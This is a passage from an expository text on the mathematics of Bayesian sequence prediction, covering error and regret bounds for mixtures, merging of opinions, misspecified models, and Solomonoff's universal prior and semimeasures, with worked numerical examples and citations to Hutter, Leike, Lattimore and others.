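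The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two measures give to the same event. For one toss of the 0.8 coin and the fair coin, it is 0.3. For two tosses it is 0.39, because two 1s have probability 0.64 with the first coin and 0.25 with the second. For an infinite sequence of tosses it is 1, because the proportion of 1s is certain to approach 0.8 with the first coin and 0.5 with the second.

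Pinsker's inequality connects the two quantities:

total variation distance ≤ √(divergence/2).

For one toss of the 0.8 coin with a forecast of 0.5, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.310.

### Why the total error is finite

Let w be the prior weight of the true source μ. The central bound takes three steps.

1. By the chain rule, ln(μ(x₁…xₙ)/ξ(x₁…xₙ)) is a sum of n terms, one for each bit. The term for bit t is the logarithm of the true conditional probability of xₜ divided by the forecast probability.
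2. Given the earlier bits, the average of this term under μ is the divergence at step t. The expected total divergence over n steps is therefore the expectation of ln(μ(x₁…xₙ)/ξ(x₁…xₙ)).
3. Since ξ dominates μ with the constant w, this logarithm is never larger than ln(1/w).

The bound does not depend on n, so the expected total divergence over all time is at most ln(1/w). Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, credit this result to Solomonoff's 1978 work. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared error in the probability of a 1 is at most half the divergence, so the expected sum of squared errors is at most ½ ln(1/w). Because this expectation is finite, the sum is finite with probability 1, so the errors tend to 0 with probability 1.

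For the three equally weighted coins, ln(1/w) is ln 3, or about 1.10. Each forecast that is wrong by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum of squares, so on average there are fewer than 55 such forecasts in an endless series of tosses. For a hypothesis with a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit is 3,466. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* gives a similar count for alphabets of any size.

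If the source is deterministic, there is no need to average over sequences. The mixture's total log loss on the true sequence is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true source. If p is the probability the mixture gives to the correct next bit, then 1 − p is at most −ln p. The probabilities it gives to wrong bits therefore add up to at most ln(1/w), as Rathmanner and Hutter state.

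For random sources, an unlucky sequence of outcomes can lead to errors far above the average. Suppose a coin is fair, and the mixture gives weight 1/2 to "fair coin" and 1/2 to "always 1". The bound on the expected total divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the first ten tosses all show 1, which has probability 1/1,024, the mixture gives a 0 on the next toss a probability of only 1/2,050. The divergence on that toss is 3.12. The first 0 eliminates the false hypothesis, and all later forecasts are exact.

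Lattimore and colleagues show that such bad luck is limited. For the three coins, their bound implies that the total divergence stays below 330 with probability at least 0.9999. The bound on the average alone would guarantee only that it stays below about 11,000 with that probability. They also use the fact that after the data x the predictor is still a mixture, with posterior weights instead of prior ones. The expected divergence still to come is therefore at most −ln w(μ|x). Before any tosses, this bound is 1.10 for each coin. After the tosses 1101, it is 0.51 if the 0.8 coin is in use and 3.29 if the 0.2 coin is.

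An agent cannot calculate its divergence from μ because it does not know μ. But it can calculate the divergence between each hypothesis's forecast and the mixture's. Let c be the average of these divergences, weighted by the posterior. Lattimore and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true divergence never exceeds c/(wδ), assuming that μ is among the hypotheses.

All these results concern the difference between the predicted and true probabilities. Their ratio need not converge to 1 for events that do not happen. Hutter considers two hypotheses under which the probability of a 1 at time t is 1/(2t³) and 1/(2t²). If the first is true, both have equal prior weight, and only 0s occur, then the mixture's probability for a 1 is over 400 times too high at time 1,000, and this factor keeps growing in proportion to t. The difference still tends to 0 because both probabilities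 do.

### Dominance, absolute continuity and weak dominance

A predictor ξ can learn from a source μ under a condition weaker than dominance, called absolute continuity. The source μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ if every event with probability 0 under ξ also has probability 0 under μ. This means that every event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under ξ.

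To separate the two conditions, Leike uses a source μ that emits 1 with probability 2/3 until the first 0 and then behaves like a fair coin. Let the predictor be the uniform measure λ. On a string x of n ones, λ(x)/μ(x) is (3/4)ⁿ, which tends to 0, so λ does not dominate μ. But μ is absolutely continuous with respect to λ. Every sequence that contains a 0 begins with exactly one of the strings 0, 10, 110, …, and after that string the two measures assign the same conditional probabilities to whatever follows. The only other sequence is 111…, which has probability 0 under both.

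Weak dominance allows ξ(x)/μ(x) to tend to 0, as long as it falls more slowly than exponentially. ξ weakly dominates μ if, with μ-probability 1, the regret ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) divided by the length of x tends to 0. Laplace's rule weakly dominates every coin, because its regret after n tosses is at most ln(n + 1). Yet no coin with bias 0 < θ < 1 is absolutely continuous with respect to Laplace's rule. If the coin has bias θ, the proportion of 1s tends to θ with probability 1, but Laplace's rule gives this event probability 0.

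| Relation of ξ to the source μ | Ratio ξ(x)/μ(x) on data from μ | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dominance | stays above a fixed positive constant on every string | the three-coin mixture, and any of its coins as the source |
| Absolute continuity | does not tend to 0, with probability 1 | the uniform measure, and the source that favours 1 until its first 0 |
| Weak dominance | may tend to 0, but more slowly than exponentially | Laplace's rule, and any fixed coin |
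| None of these | falls exponentially | a coin of 1/3, and a coin of 2/3 as the source |

Each of the first three relations implies the next. In the last example, both coins give every finite string a positive probability, but this is not enough for learning, because the predictor is a fixed coin whose forecast never changes.

### The ratio as a gambler's fortune

The ratio ξ(x)/μ(x) can be read as a gambler's fortune. Suppose a bookmaker knows μ and offers fair odds, so that a successful bet on the bit b returns 1/μ(b|x) times the stake. A gambler starts with £1 and, before each bit, divides the whole fortune between 0 and 1 in the proportions ξ(0|x) and ξ(1|x). If b occurs, the fortune is multiplied by ξ(b|x)/μ(b|x). After the string x, the gambler therefore has ξ(x)/μ(x) pounds.

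When both bits are possible, the average of this factor under μ is ξ(0|x) + ξ(1|x) = 1, so on average the gambler neither gains nor loses. A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present value. Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that never becomes negative converges to a finite value with probability 1.

The gambler's chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 1 in 100. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped at £100 would end with more than £1 on average, which is impossible at fair odds. The posterior weight of the true hypothesis μ is its prior weight divided by the gambler's fortune, so the chance that the posterior weight ever falls to a hundredth of the prior weight is also at most 1 in 100.

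If μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, the fortune converges to a positive value. The factors by which it changes then tend to 1, so the forecasts for the bits that occur approach the true probabilities. If the fortune tends to 0 instead, the factors may stay away from 1.

### Strong merging and its converse

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much stronger form of convergence, called strong merging. If μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, then with μ-probability 1 the total variation distance between μ(·|x) and ξ(·|x), taken over all events in the infinite future, tends to 0 as x grows. These include events that no finite record can settle, such as "a 0 will occur infinitely often".

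The inverse ratio R = μ(x)/ξ(x), which measures the evidence for μ against ξ, helps to explain why. Let R* be its limit as x grows. The total variation distance after x is half the average of |R*/R − 1| under ξ(·|x), so it measures how much R is still expected to change relative to its current value. Once little further change is expected, μ and ξ give nearly the same probability to every future event.

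*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents the theorem as a result about two people with different priors who see the same data. According to QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, their forecasts converge with probability 1 under both people's beliefs if each person's probability measure is absolutely continuous with respect to the other's. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, on this reading, the theorem concerns only a Bayesian's own beliefs. One forecaster is certain that the other's forecasts will approach their own, but both could be wrong about the world. The theorem implies convergence to the truth only if μ is the actual source of the data.

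Kalai and Lehrer (1992), in *Weak and strong merging of opinions*, studied merging because of its role in games and economies where people learn over time. Leike credits them with a converse: if ξ gives positive probability to every finite string that μ does, strong merging requires absolute continuity. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) also contains a proof. Strong merging fails without absolute continuity because some event E then has probability 0 under ξ and a positive probability α under μ. No data can raise ξ(E|x) above 0, so merging would require μ(E|x) to tend to 0. But it can't, because the average of μ(E|x) over all strings x of length n, weighted by μ(x), is α for every n.

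Minimum description length, which selects one hypothesis instead of averaging, can select one that rules out finite strings the true source allows. Leike cites a theorem of Hutter's that the selected hypotheses still merge strongly with any true source on the method's countable list. The selected hypothesis may keep changing forever, even though the forecasts converge.

### Weak and almost weak merging

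Weak merging requires agreement only about the near future. For every fixed k, the total variation distance over the next k bits must tend to 0. Laplace's rule merges weakly with every coin, since its estimate (s + 1)/(n + 2) approaches θ. It does not merge strongly with any coin with 0 < θ < 1, because it always gives probability 0 to the event that the proportion of 1s approaches exactly θ.

No other predictor merges strongly with every coin either, a result that Leike attributes to the mathematician Daniil Ryabko. For each θ, let A(θ) be the event that the proportion of 1s approaches θ. No two of these events can occur together, so a measure can give positive probability to only countably many of them. For any other θ, the measure gives A(θ) probability 0 at the start and after every update, although A(θ) has probability 1 when the coin's bias is θ.

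Lehrer and Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* introduced almost weak merging, which requires the distance to tend to 0 only on average over time, so bad forecasts are allowed as long as they become rare. Suppose the true sequence is 111…, and a predictor gives each 1 a probability of 1, except in places 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it gives 1/2. It makes 10 bad forecasts in the first thousand places and 20 in the first million. Weak merging fails because there are infinitely many bad forecasts, but their proportion tends to 0. The ratio ξ(x)/μ(x) halves at each of these places and so falls roughly like 1/n, which is slow enough for weak dominance. Lehrer and Smorodinsky proved that weak dominance implies almost weak merging.

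### How finite data can support a belief about all ravens

An observer who has seen only finitely many ravens wants to know whether all ravens are black. Leike treats this as a problem of merging. Each observation is a black raven, a non-black raven, a black non-raven, or a non-black non-raven. The hypothesis H is the set of all infinite sequences of observations in which every raven is black.

Suppose the true source μ never produces such a raven, so μ(H) = 1, and μ has positive prior weight. The mixture then merges strongly with μ. Since μ(H|x) is always 1, the mixture's probability for H, ξ(H|x), must tend to 1.

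For example, suppose two hypotheses have equal prior weight. Under both, a tenth of all observations are ravens and the other objects appear with the same frequencies. Under the first, every raven is black; under the second, each raven has a 1 per cent chance of being another colour. In an infinite sequence, the second hypothesis is certain to produce a raven that isn't black, so ξ(H|x) is the posterior weight of the first. After n black ravens and none of another colour, this weight is 1/(1 + 0.99ⁿ), which is 0.73 for a hundred ravens and over 0.99 for five hundred, but never reaches 1. The conclusion depends on the prior, since Laplace's uniform prior would keep ξ(H|x) at 0.

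Even when a predictor converges to H, the hypothesis that all ravens are black, seeing a black raven can lower its probability for H. Leike quotes an example by the statistician I. J. Good. One world contains 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another contains 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world. If both worlds were equally probable beforehand, picking a black raven lowers the probability of H from 1/2 to about 0.09. Leike and Hutter found that the same can happen with Solomonoff's prior. On a computable sequence of observations, there are infinitely many time steps at which seeing a black raven would lower the probability of H.

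### Good guesses from false beliefs

Accurate probabilities lead to good decisions. Suppose each decision has a loss between 0 and 1 and does not affect the data, and let L be the expected total loss of someone who knows μ. Hutter proves that decisions based on the mixture lose at most 2D + 2√(LD) more, where D is the expected total divergence and therefore at most ln(1/w). In 5,000 tosses of the 0.8 coin, someone who knows the coin and always guesses 1 makes about 1,000 errors. By Hutter's bound, the three-coin mixture makes at most about 69 more. Leike gives a sharper bound of D/ε extra errors for sources whose probabilities always differ from 1/2 by at least ε. For the 0.8 coin, this is fewer than four extra errors, however many times the coin is tossed.

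Good guesses do not imply accurate beliefs, however. Leike's example is a coin that shows 1 with probability 1/3 and a predictor that always puts that probability at 1/4. Both probabilities are below 1/2, so the best guess is always 0, and the predictor makes exactly as many errors as someone who knows the coin. Yet its beliefs never merge with the truth, even weakly. The mistake would affect other decisions. For example, a ticket that costs 30p and pays £1 if the next toss shows 1 is worth buying at a probability of 1/3, but not at 1/4. The predictor's expected log loss is also higher, by about 25 bits over a thousand tosses.

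### When the true source is missing

Without realizability, the theorems above no longer apply. Suppose the hypotheses are still the coins 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, but the real coin shows 1 with probability 0.65. The average log loss of each hypothesis exceeds that of the true coin by its divergence:

| Hypothesis | Difference from 0.65 | Divergence per toss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.477 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.046 |
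| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.061 |

The fair coin and the 0.8 coin are equally far from 0.65, but the fair coin has the smaller divergence. By the law of large numbers, its weight relative to each of the others eventually grows exponentially, so its posterior weight tends to 1. The mixture's forecast therefore converges to 0.5, an error of 0.15.

The predictor can take many tosses to settle on the fair coin. The 0.8 coin fits the data better whenever the proportion of 1s is above 0.661, which still happens with a probability of about 24 per cent after 1,000 tosses and about 1 per cent after 10,000.

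The posterior weights give no sign of the problem. The quantity c that Lattimore and colleagues use to bound an agent's error also tends to 0 here, because the mixture's forecast converges to that of its leading hypothesis. A simple check that doesn't rely on the listed hypotheses would reveal the problem, since about 6,500 ones in 10,000 tosses is 30 standard deviations above the mean for a fair coin.

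The statistician Robert Berk studied this situation in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). He proved, for independent observations and under fairly general conditions, that the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. Two or more hypotheses can tie. For example, if the only hypotheses are 0.2 and 0.8 and the coin is fair, the odds between them depend only on the surplus of 1s over 0s. A surplus of ten 1s, which is ordinary after a hundred tosses, gives odds of about a million to one. The surplus returns to 0 and changes sign infinitely often, so the agent keeps switching from being almost certain of one false hypothesis to being almost certain of the other.

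Later work found that larger classes can behave worse. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (2017), Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen simulated regression problems in which the noise level varied between observations, although every hypothesis assumed it was constant. As the data grew, the posterior moved to worse and more complicated models. Their remedy is to raise the probability each hypothesis assigns to the data to a power below 1 before updating, which makes the agent learn more slowly.

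A mixture can still predict well when the true source is missing from its list, provided the list contains hypotheses arbitrarily close to that source. Suppose a mixture gives positive weight to every coin with a rational θ, and the true θ is the irrational number 1/√2, about 0.7071. The coin with θ = 0.7 has a divergence of 0.00012 per toss from the true coin, and the one with θ = 0.707 has less than 0.00000003. The mixture's regret relative to each rational coin is bounded, so its extra loss per toss compared with the true coin tends to 0. The mixture therefore weakly dominates the true coin and merges with it almost weakly. Strong merging fails because the mixture gives probability 0 to the event that the proportion of 1s approaches 1/√2. Leike makes the same argument for Solomonoff's prior and coins with an uncomputable θ.

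Prediction with expert advice does not require realizability because it makes no assumption about the source. It treats the hypotheses as experts and compares the predictor with the best of them, as the regret bound does for log loss. The guarantee is weaker when the loss is the number of errors. With N experts and n rounds, a predictor that randomizes its guesses can keep its expected number of errors within √(½ n ln N) of the best expert's. For three experts and 1,000 rounds, this margin is about 23 errors.

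Hutter notes that bounds for expert advice hold on every sequence, but a predictor outside the pool can always do much better. His own bounds hold only on average and only if the true source is in the class, but when it is, no predictor has a significantly lower expected loss than the mixture. In the example with the 0.65 coin, the mixture loses at most 1.58 bits more than the best of its three coins. It still loses about 1,000 bits over 1,000 tosses, compared with 934 for a predictor that knows the coin's bias. Expanding the pool to 99 equally weighted coins, with biases from 0.01 to 0.99, would include the 0.65 coin and raise the regret bound to only 6.63 bits.

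## Solomonoff's universal prior

Solomonoff's prior is a mixture whose hypotheses include every computable measure, so the regret and convergence bounds for mixtures hold for every such measure. It is usually defined without explicit hypotheses or weights, as the probability M(x) that a universal machine's output begins with x when its input consists of coin flips.

### Monotone machines with random input

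A sequence of observations has no end, so the machine must be able to print forever. A monotone machine reads bits from an input tape, calculates on a second tape and prints bits on a third. It can't change a bit it has printed, so further input can only extend the output.

Let T be a monotone machine. An input p is a minimal program for x if reading p is enough to make T print x, possibly followed by more bits, and no shorter prefix of p is enough. Coin flips begin with p with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)). No minimal program for x is a prefix of another, so the probability that T prints something beginning with x is

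the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all minimal programs p for x.

For example, suppose T prints 0s forever if its input starts with 0. If the input starts with 10, T copies the rest of the input to its output. If it starts with 11, T prints 01 and then runs forever without printing anything else.

| x | Minimal programs for x | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0, 100, 11 | 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/4 = 7/8 |
| 1 | 101 | 1/8 |
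| 00 | 0, 1000 | 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 |
| 01 | 1001, 11 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| 010 | 10010 | 1/32 |
| 011 | 10011 | 1/32 |

A universal monotone machine U first reads a prefix-free codeword vᵢ, which identifies machine i, and then simulates machine i on the rest of its input. M(x) is the sum above for U. If a program p prints the binary digits of π forever, M gives the first n digits a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ(p)) for every n.

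M is lower semicomputable, because dovetailing finds more and more of the inputs that produce x, and their total probability rises towards M(x).

### Programs that stop printing

T's probabilities do not form a measure, because in the table the string 01 has probability 5/16 but its extensions 010 and 011 together have only 1/16. The missing 1/4 is the probability of the input 11, after which T prints 01 and nothing more.

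U has programs like this for every string x, and no procedure can filter them all out. For example, a program can print a 1, simulate program i on a blank tape, and print more 1s only if the simulation halts. We would have to decide whether program i halts to find out whether the output stops after the first 1.

M therefore satisfies only two inequalities:

M(ε) ≤ 1

M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x) for every string x

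A nonnegative function with these properties is called a semimeasure. According to Sterkenburg, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are exactly the functions that monotone machines produce from coin flips. A machine produces a computable measure if its output is infinite with probability 1.

### Why semimeasures have a universal member

No computable measure dominates all the others. Suppose a computable measure μ* did. We could then compute an infinite binary sequence by always choosing a next bit to which μ* gives a conditional probability of at most 2/3. The measure that gives this sequence probability 1 is also computable, so to dominate it, μ* would have to keep the probability of the first n bits above some fixed positive constant for every n. But that probability is at most (2/3)ⁿ, which eventually falls below any such constant.

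The same construction doesn't work against M because M's conditional probabilities are only limit computable. A program may never be able to confirm that one of them is at most 2/3, which leaves it no reliable way to choose the next bit. There is a universal lower semicomputable semimeasure but no universal computable measure, just as there is a universal program for the partial computable functions but not for the total ones.

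To see that M is such a member, note that a program can list all monotone machines. It only has to write down every possible table of instructions for a machine with these three tapes, and it doesn't need to check whether the output ever stops. Let νᵢ be the semimeasure that machine i produces. U runs machine i with probability 2^(−ℓ(vᵢ)), so

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(vᵢ)) νᵢ(x) over all i.

The list contains every lower semicomputable semimeasure, and M is at least a positive constant times each of them. M is also lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class it dominates.

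Solomonoff's own mixture contained only proper measures, and Levin widened the class to include semimeasures in order to make the mixture lower semicomputable (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013, *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture*). In *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, Hutter (2003) defined seven classes of measures and semimeasures by how computable they are, and asked for each of the 49 ordered pairs whether the first class has a member that dominates every member of the second.

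### The mixture form

The formula for M is already a Bayesian mixture, with weights that depend on the codewords of U. We can also choose the weights directly:

ξ(x) = the sum of 2^(−K(i)) νᵢ(x) over all i.

The mixtures M and ξ agree up to constant factors. Since a program can approximate K(i) from above, it can approximate the weights 2^(−K(i)) from below, so ξ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure. M therefore dominates ξ. M is also one of the terms in the sum for ξ, so ξ dominates M. If both domination constants are 2⁻²⁰, for example, the two probabilities of a string differ by a factor of at most about a million, regardless of the string's length.

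*(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) compares three descriptions of a universal prior: the output distribution of a universal monotone machine fed with coin flips, a mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and a lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others. The first two give exactly the same set of priors when the mixture weights are computable, a result that Sterkenburg presents as a representation theorem. The third description is wider, because some lower semicomputable semimeasures dominate the whole class without being such mixtures.

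### Dominance over a computable source

If μ is a computable measure, the constant in the dominance inequality depends on K(μ):

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ) − c) μ(x) for every string x.

The reason is the same as for m(x) in the coding theorem. The coin flips may begin with a program for μ and a fixed routine that uses the remaining flips to sample a sequence from μ.

The routine reads those flips as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. For a coin with θ = 0.7, it cuts the interval from 0 to 1 at 0.3 and prints 0 if the number is left of the cut and 1 if it is right of it. If the first flip is 1, the number is at least 0.5, so the routine can print a 1 at once. It then cuts the interval from 0.3 to 1 in the same proportions, at 0.51, and needs more flips to determine which side the number is on. The length of each piece equals the probability of the string it represents, so the routine prints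 every string x with probability μ(x).

M's total log loss on any string therefore exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) + c bits.

### The number of bad forecasts

The convergence bound for mixtures also holds for M, although M's two forecasts may add up to less than 1. Adding the missing probability to the forecast for 0 leaves the forecast for 1 unchanged and can only lower the log loss, so the squared error in the forecast for 1 is still at most half the divergence. With w = 2^(−K(μ) − c), the expected sum of squared errors is therefore at most ½ ln(1/w).

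If K(μ) is 100 bits and we ignore c, the limit is the same as the one already found for a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. On average, at most about 3,470 forecasts are wrong by 0.1 or more, however long the sequence is. Each bit of the constant c raises this limit by about 35 forecasts. If c were 100,000 bits, the size that Hutter allows for the interpreter of a "natural" programming system, it would add about 3.5 million forecasts to the limit.

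Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, limit how far the total prediction error on an unlucky sequence can exceed the average. Their bound measures error by the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. For K(μ) = 100, again leaving out c, it implies that with probability at least 0.9999, fewer than about 35,100 forecasts are wrong by 0.1 or more. The bound on the average alone would give a limit of about 35 million at the same probability.

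For a computable sequence, the halving argument gives a simpler bound. If a 1,000-bit program makes U print the sequence, M(x) is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for every prefix x of the sequence. A predictor that always chooses the bit with the higher probability under M therefore makes at most 1,000 errors. Leike points out that a shorter program would improve the bound, but no algorithm can find the shortest one.

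### Fast in total, slow at single steps

Leike describes the convergence of M as both fast and slow. The total error is small, but no computable function that tends to 0 bounds the error at every step.

To see why, take a computable sequence, such as 000…. A program that contains the shortest description of a number n can print the first n − 1 bits correctly and then print the wrong bit. M therefore gives the wrong bit at step n a probability of at least 2^(−K(n) − c). This lower bound is much higher when n has a short description. In the self-delimiting code used earlier, a typical number slightly above 2³⁰ takes 43 bits, whereas 2³⁰ itself can be described by its exponent, 30, in 13 bits. By this estimate, the lower bound on the probability M gives to a 1 after a long run of 0s is about a billion times higher at step 2³⁰ than at a typical step nearby.

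Suppose some computable function f tends to 0 and is never smaller than M's probability for the wrong bit. For each k, let n be the first number with f(n) < 2⁻ᵏ. We can compute n from k, so K(n) is at most 2 log k plus a constant. The probability of the wrong bit at step n is therefore at least a constant times 1/k², which exceeds 2⁻ᵏ, and hence f(n), when k is large. This contradicts the assumption about f.

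The probabilities that M gives to wrong bits on the sequence still add up to at most ln 2 times the length of the program that prints it, so unusually high values must be rare. But an agent can't calculate in advance when M's error will fall below one in a million and stay there.

### A coin with an uncomputable bias

A coin whose probability θ of showing 1 is uncomputable is not one of M's hypotheses, but M still predicts it well because M dominates Laplace's rule, whose regret grows only logarithmically. Over a million tosses, M's total loss exceeds the loss from forecasting with θ by at most 20 bits plus a constant. If we ignore the constant, the expected number of those million forecasts that miss θ by 0.1 or more is at most about 690. The average extra loss per toss tends to 0, so M merges almost weakly with the coin.

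M can't merge strongly with the true distribution, because no program can calculate θ, the true probability of a 1. Suppose that after some record x, M's probabilities for all future events were within 0.1 of the true ones. Then a program containing x and a good approximation to M(x) could calculate θ. It would improve its lower approximations to M(xy), for all strings y of length n, until they added up to 80 per cent of M(x). The median proportion of 1s in these strings, weighted by the approximations, would be as close to θ as we like for large enough n.

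Leike's argument for the same conclusion, that M gives probability 0 to the event that the proportion of 1s approaches θ, fails for some uncomputable θ. If θ is Chaitin's Ω, a computable source can set the coin's bias at toss t to the approximation to Ω after t rounds of dovetailing. The proportion of 1s from this source approaches Ω with probability 1, so M gives the event a positive probability.

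### Failures on individual random sequences

M's forecasts converge with probability 1, but this doesn't specify which sequences are exceptions. For some universal semimeasures M, the exceptions include Martin-Löf random sequences, even though these pass every computable test of randomness. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) recounts that a published proof of convergence on every Martin-Löf random sequence had a gap, which can't be closed because of these counterexamples.

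Hutter and Muchnik constructed a counterexample for the fair coin. They define a sequence α from M, one bit at a time. The nth bit is 0 if M gives the first n − 1 bits followed by 0 a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and otherwise it is 1. By induction, the first n bits of α have a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ under M. If the nth bit is 0, this holds by definition. If it is 1, the first n − 1 bits have a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ⁺¹ and their extension by 0 has more than 2⁻ⁿ, so their extension by 1 has less than 2⁻ⁿ. By Levin's criterion, a sequence is Martin-Löf random for a computable measure μ exactly when M(x)/μ(x) stays bounded over its prefixes x, so α is random for the fair coin.

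We next construct a semimeasure ν that predicts many of α's bits too confidently. We read α as a binary number and define ν(x) as the length of the part of the interval Γₓ to the left of α. A program can approximate α from below, so ν is lower semicomputable. Wherever α has a 0, all the sequences that match α before that bit but have a 1 there lie to the right of α, so ν predicts the 0 with certainty.

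Hutter and Muchnik then combine ν and M with weights of 8/9 and 1/9. The mixture dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure because M does. But wherever α has a 0 followed by a 1, the mixture gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3 instead of 1/2. This pattern occurs at about a quarter of the places in α, so the forecasts never converge.

This left open whether a better choice of universal prior would avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter proved that every universal mixture fails on some Martin-Löf random sequence. They use a semimeasure that agrees with M along α but gives probability 0 to every string with a 1 where the rule for α requires a 0. As the bits of α are observed, the semimeasure's posterior weight never falls below its prior weight, because it gives those bits the same probability as M does. At each 0 in α, it leaves unassigned the probability that M would give to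 a 1. The mixture's forecasts for 0 and 1 therefore repeatedly add up to less than 1 by at least a fixed amount. A longer proof shows that the forecast for the bit that occurs doesn't converge to 1/2 either.

*Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends Hutter and Muchnik's argument, and one of Lattimore and Hutter's, from the fair coin to other computable measures that satisfy a boundedness condition. Saarinen counts these failures against the view that Solomonoff's predictor is a gold standard for learning. They matter less when the data come from a computable source, since the exceptional sequences together have probability 0 and the error bounds above still hold. The sequence α is also very unusual, because its definition refers to M and computing it requires an oracle for the halting problem. Lattimore and Hutter cite a proof that every universal semimeasure converges on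 all 2-random sequences for the fair coin, which are those that remain random even for tests that can use such an oracle.

Hutter and Muchnik avoided the failures by giving up dominance over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. They constructed a lower semicomputable semimeasure W that converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence of every computable measure. W is a mixture of the computable measures and of functions that behave almost exactly like measures up to some length and give probability 0 to all longer strings. A program can list all of these measures and functions. Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether a universal semimeasure that isn't a mixture could converge on all the random sequences.

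### Monotone complexity

The monotone complexity Km(x) is the length of the shortest input that makes U print something beginning with x. For the first n binary digits of π, Km is at most the length of a program that prints every binary digit of π, whereas K also includes the information needed to specify n.

The shortest program contributes 2^(−Km(x)) to the sum for M(x), so M(x) is at least this large. The other programs can add more than a constant factor, contrary to what the coding theorem suggests. Gács proved in 1983 that −log M(x) and Km(x) are not equal up to a constant. Leike cites a 2011 result by Adam Day that the gap reaches the order of log log ℓ(x) for infinitely many strings. This grows very slowly, from about 4.3 for a million bits to 4.9 for a billion.

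The proof of the coding theorem doesn't carry over to M because it gives each string its own codeword. Under m, the distribution in that theorem, the probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so there is room for every codeword. Under M, the strings of each length have a total probability above a fixed positive constant, so the sum over all lengths is infinite. A string therefore has to share its codewords with its continuations. The approximations to M(x0) and M(x1) may still be rising when the procedure that assigns codewords divides the space between x0 and x1, and it can't undo earlier assignments.

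The gap makes little difference for prediction. Levin proved that 2^(−Km(x)) dominates every computable measure, and Leike derives strong merging and similar error bounds from this. A predictor based on the single shortest program thus has the same kinds of guarantees as one that sums over all programs.

### What the missing probability means

The semimeasure loss at x is the missing probability, M(x) − M(x0) − M(x1). If the data come from a computable measure, the loss as a share of M(x) tends to 0 with probability 1, because M's forecasts for 0 and 1 converge to probabilities that sum to 1. This share can be large at first. In the toy machine, the conditional probabilities of 0 and 1 after 01 are each 0.1, so the missing share is 0.8.

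Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare two interpretations of semimeasure loss. In the first, the sequence may end, and the loss at x is the probability that x is the whole sequence. They prove that every semimeasure with value 1 on the empty string corresponds in this way to exactly one ordinary probability measure on the set of finite and infinite sequences. For the toy machine, this measure assigns probability 1/4 to the finite sequence 01.

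On the second interpretation, the missing probability represents ignorance about how the sequence continues. A semimeasure stands for a credal set, a set of probability measures that the agent doesn't choose between. The set contains every measure that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. After 01, the toy machine's credal set allows any probability between 0.1 and 0.9 that the next bit is 1.

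Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss matches a real chance of the sequence ending. Sterkenburg objects that this interpretation conflicts with the reason for studying binary sequences, which is that bits can encode any prediction problem. We should then be able to encode the end of the data too, for example by putting a 1 before every observation and printing 0s forever once there are no more. M would still have missing probability on these encoded sequences, because programs can stop producing output whatever that output represents. So the loss can't simply be the probability that the observations end. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures mainly as a formal device for getting a class with a universal member.

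Solomonoff's normalization removes the missing probability by rescaling the two forecasts at each step:

M_norm(b|x) = M(xb)/(M(x0) + M(x1)).

No forecast gets smaller, so M_norm(x) ≥ M(x), and the regret and convergence bounds still hold. Another method, due to Gács, removes the contribution of every program whose output is finite and then multiplies all probabilities by a single constant. The two methods can give different forecasts, as they do for the toy machine:

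| Record | Probability of 1 without normalization | Solomonoff's normalization | Gács's method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.1 |
| 01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After the record 0, no probability is missing, so Solomonoff's method changes nothing. The input 11 still counts in favour of a 1 because it prints one more bit before it stops, whereas Gács's method has already excluded that input. Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute missing probability.

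Normalization improves some forecasts. Consider a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it and the other bits follow no computable rule. Leike reports a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and coauthors that M_norm learns to predict the repeated bits, with probabilities that tend to 1. M can fail to do so. Normalization also helps with the black ravens. On a computable sequence, seeing a black raven would lower M_norm's probability that all ravens are black at only finitely many steps, rather than infinitely many as with M.

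Unlike M, however, M_norm is only limit computable, not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg therefore asks why anyone who accepts M_norm should not prefer a direct mixture of all limit-computable measures.

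## From predicting sequences to acting in an unknown environment

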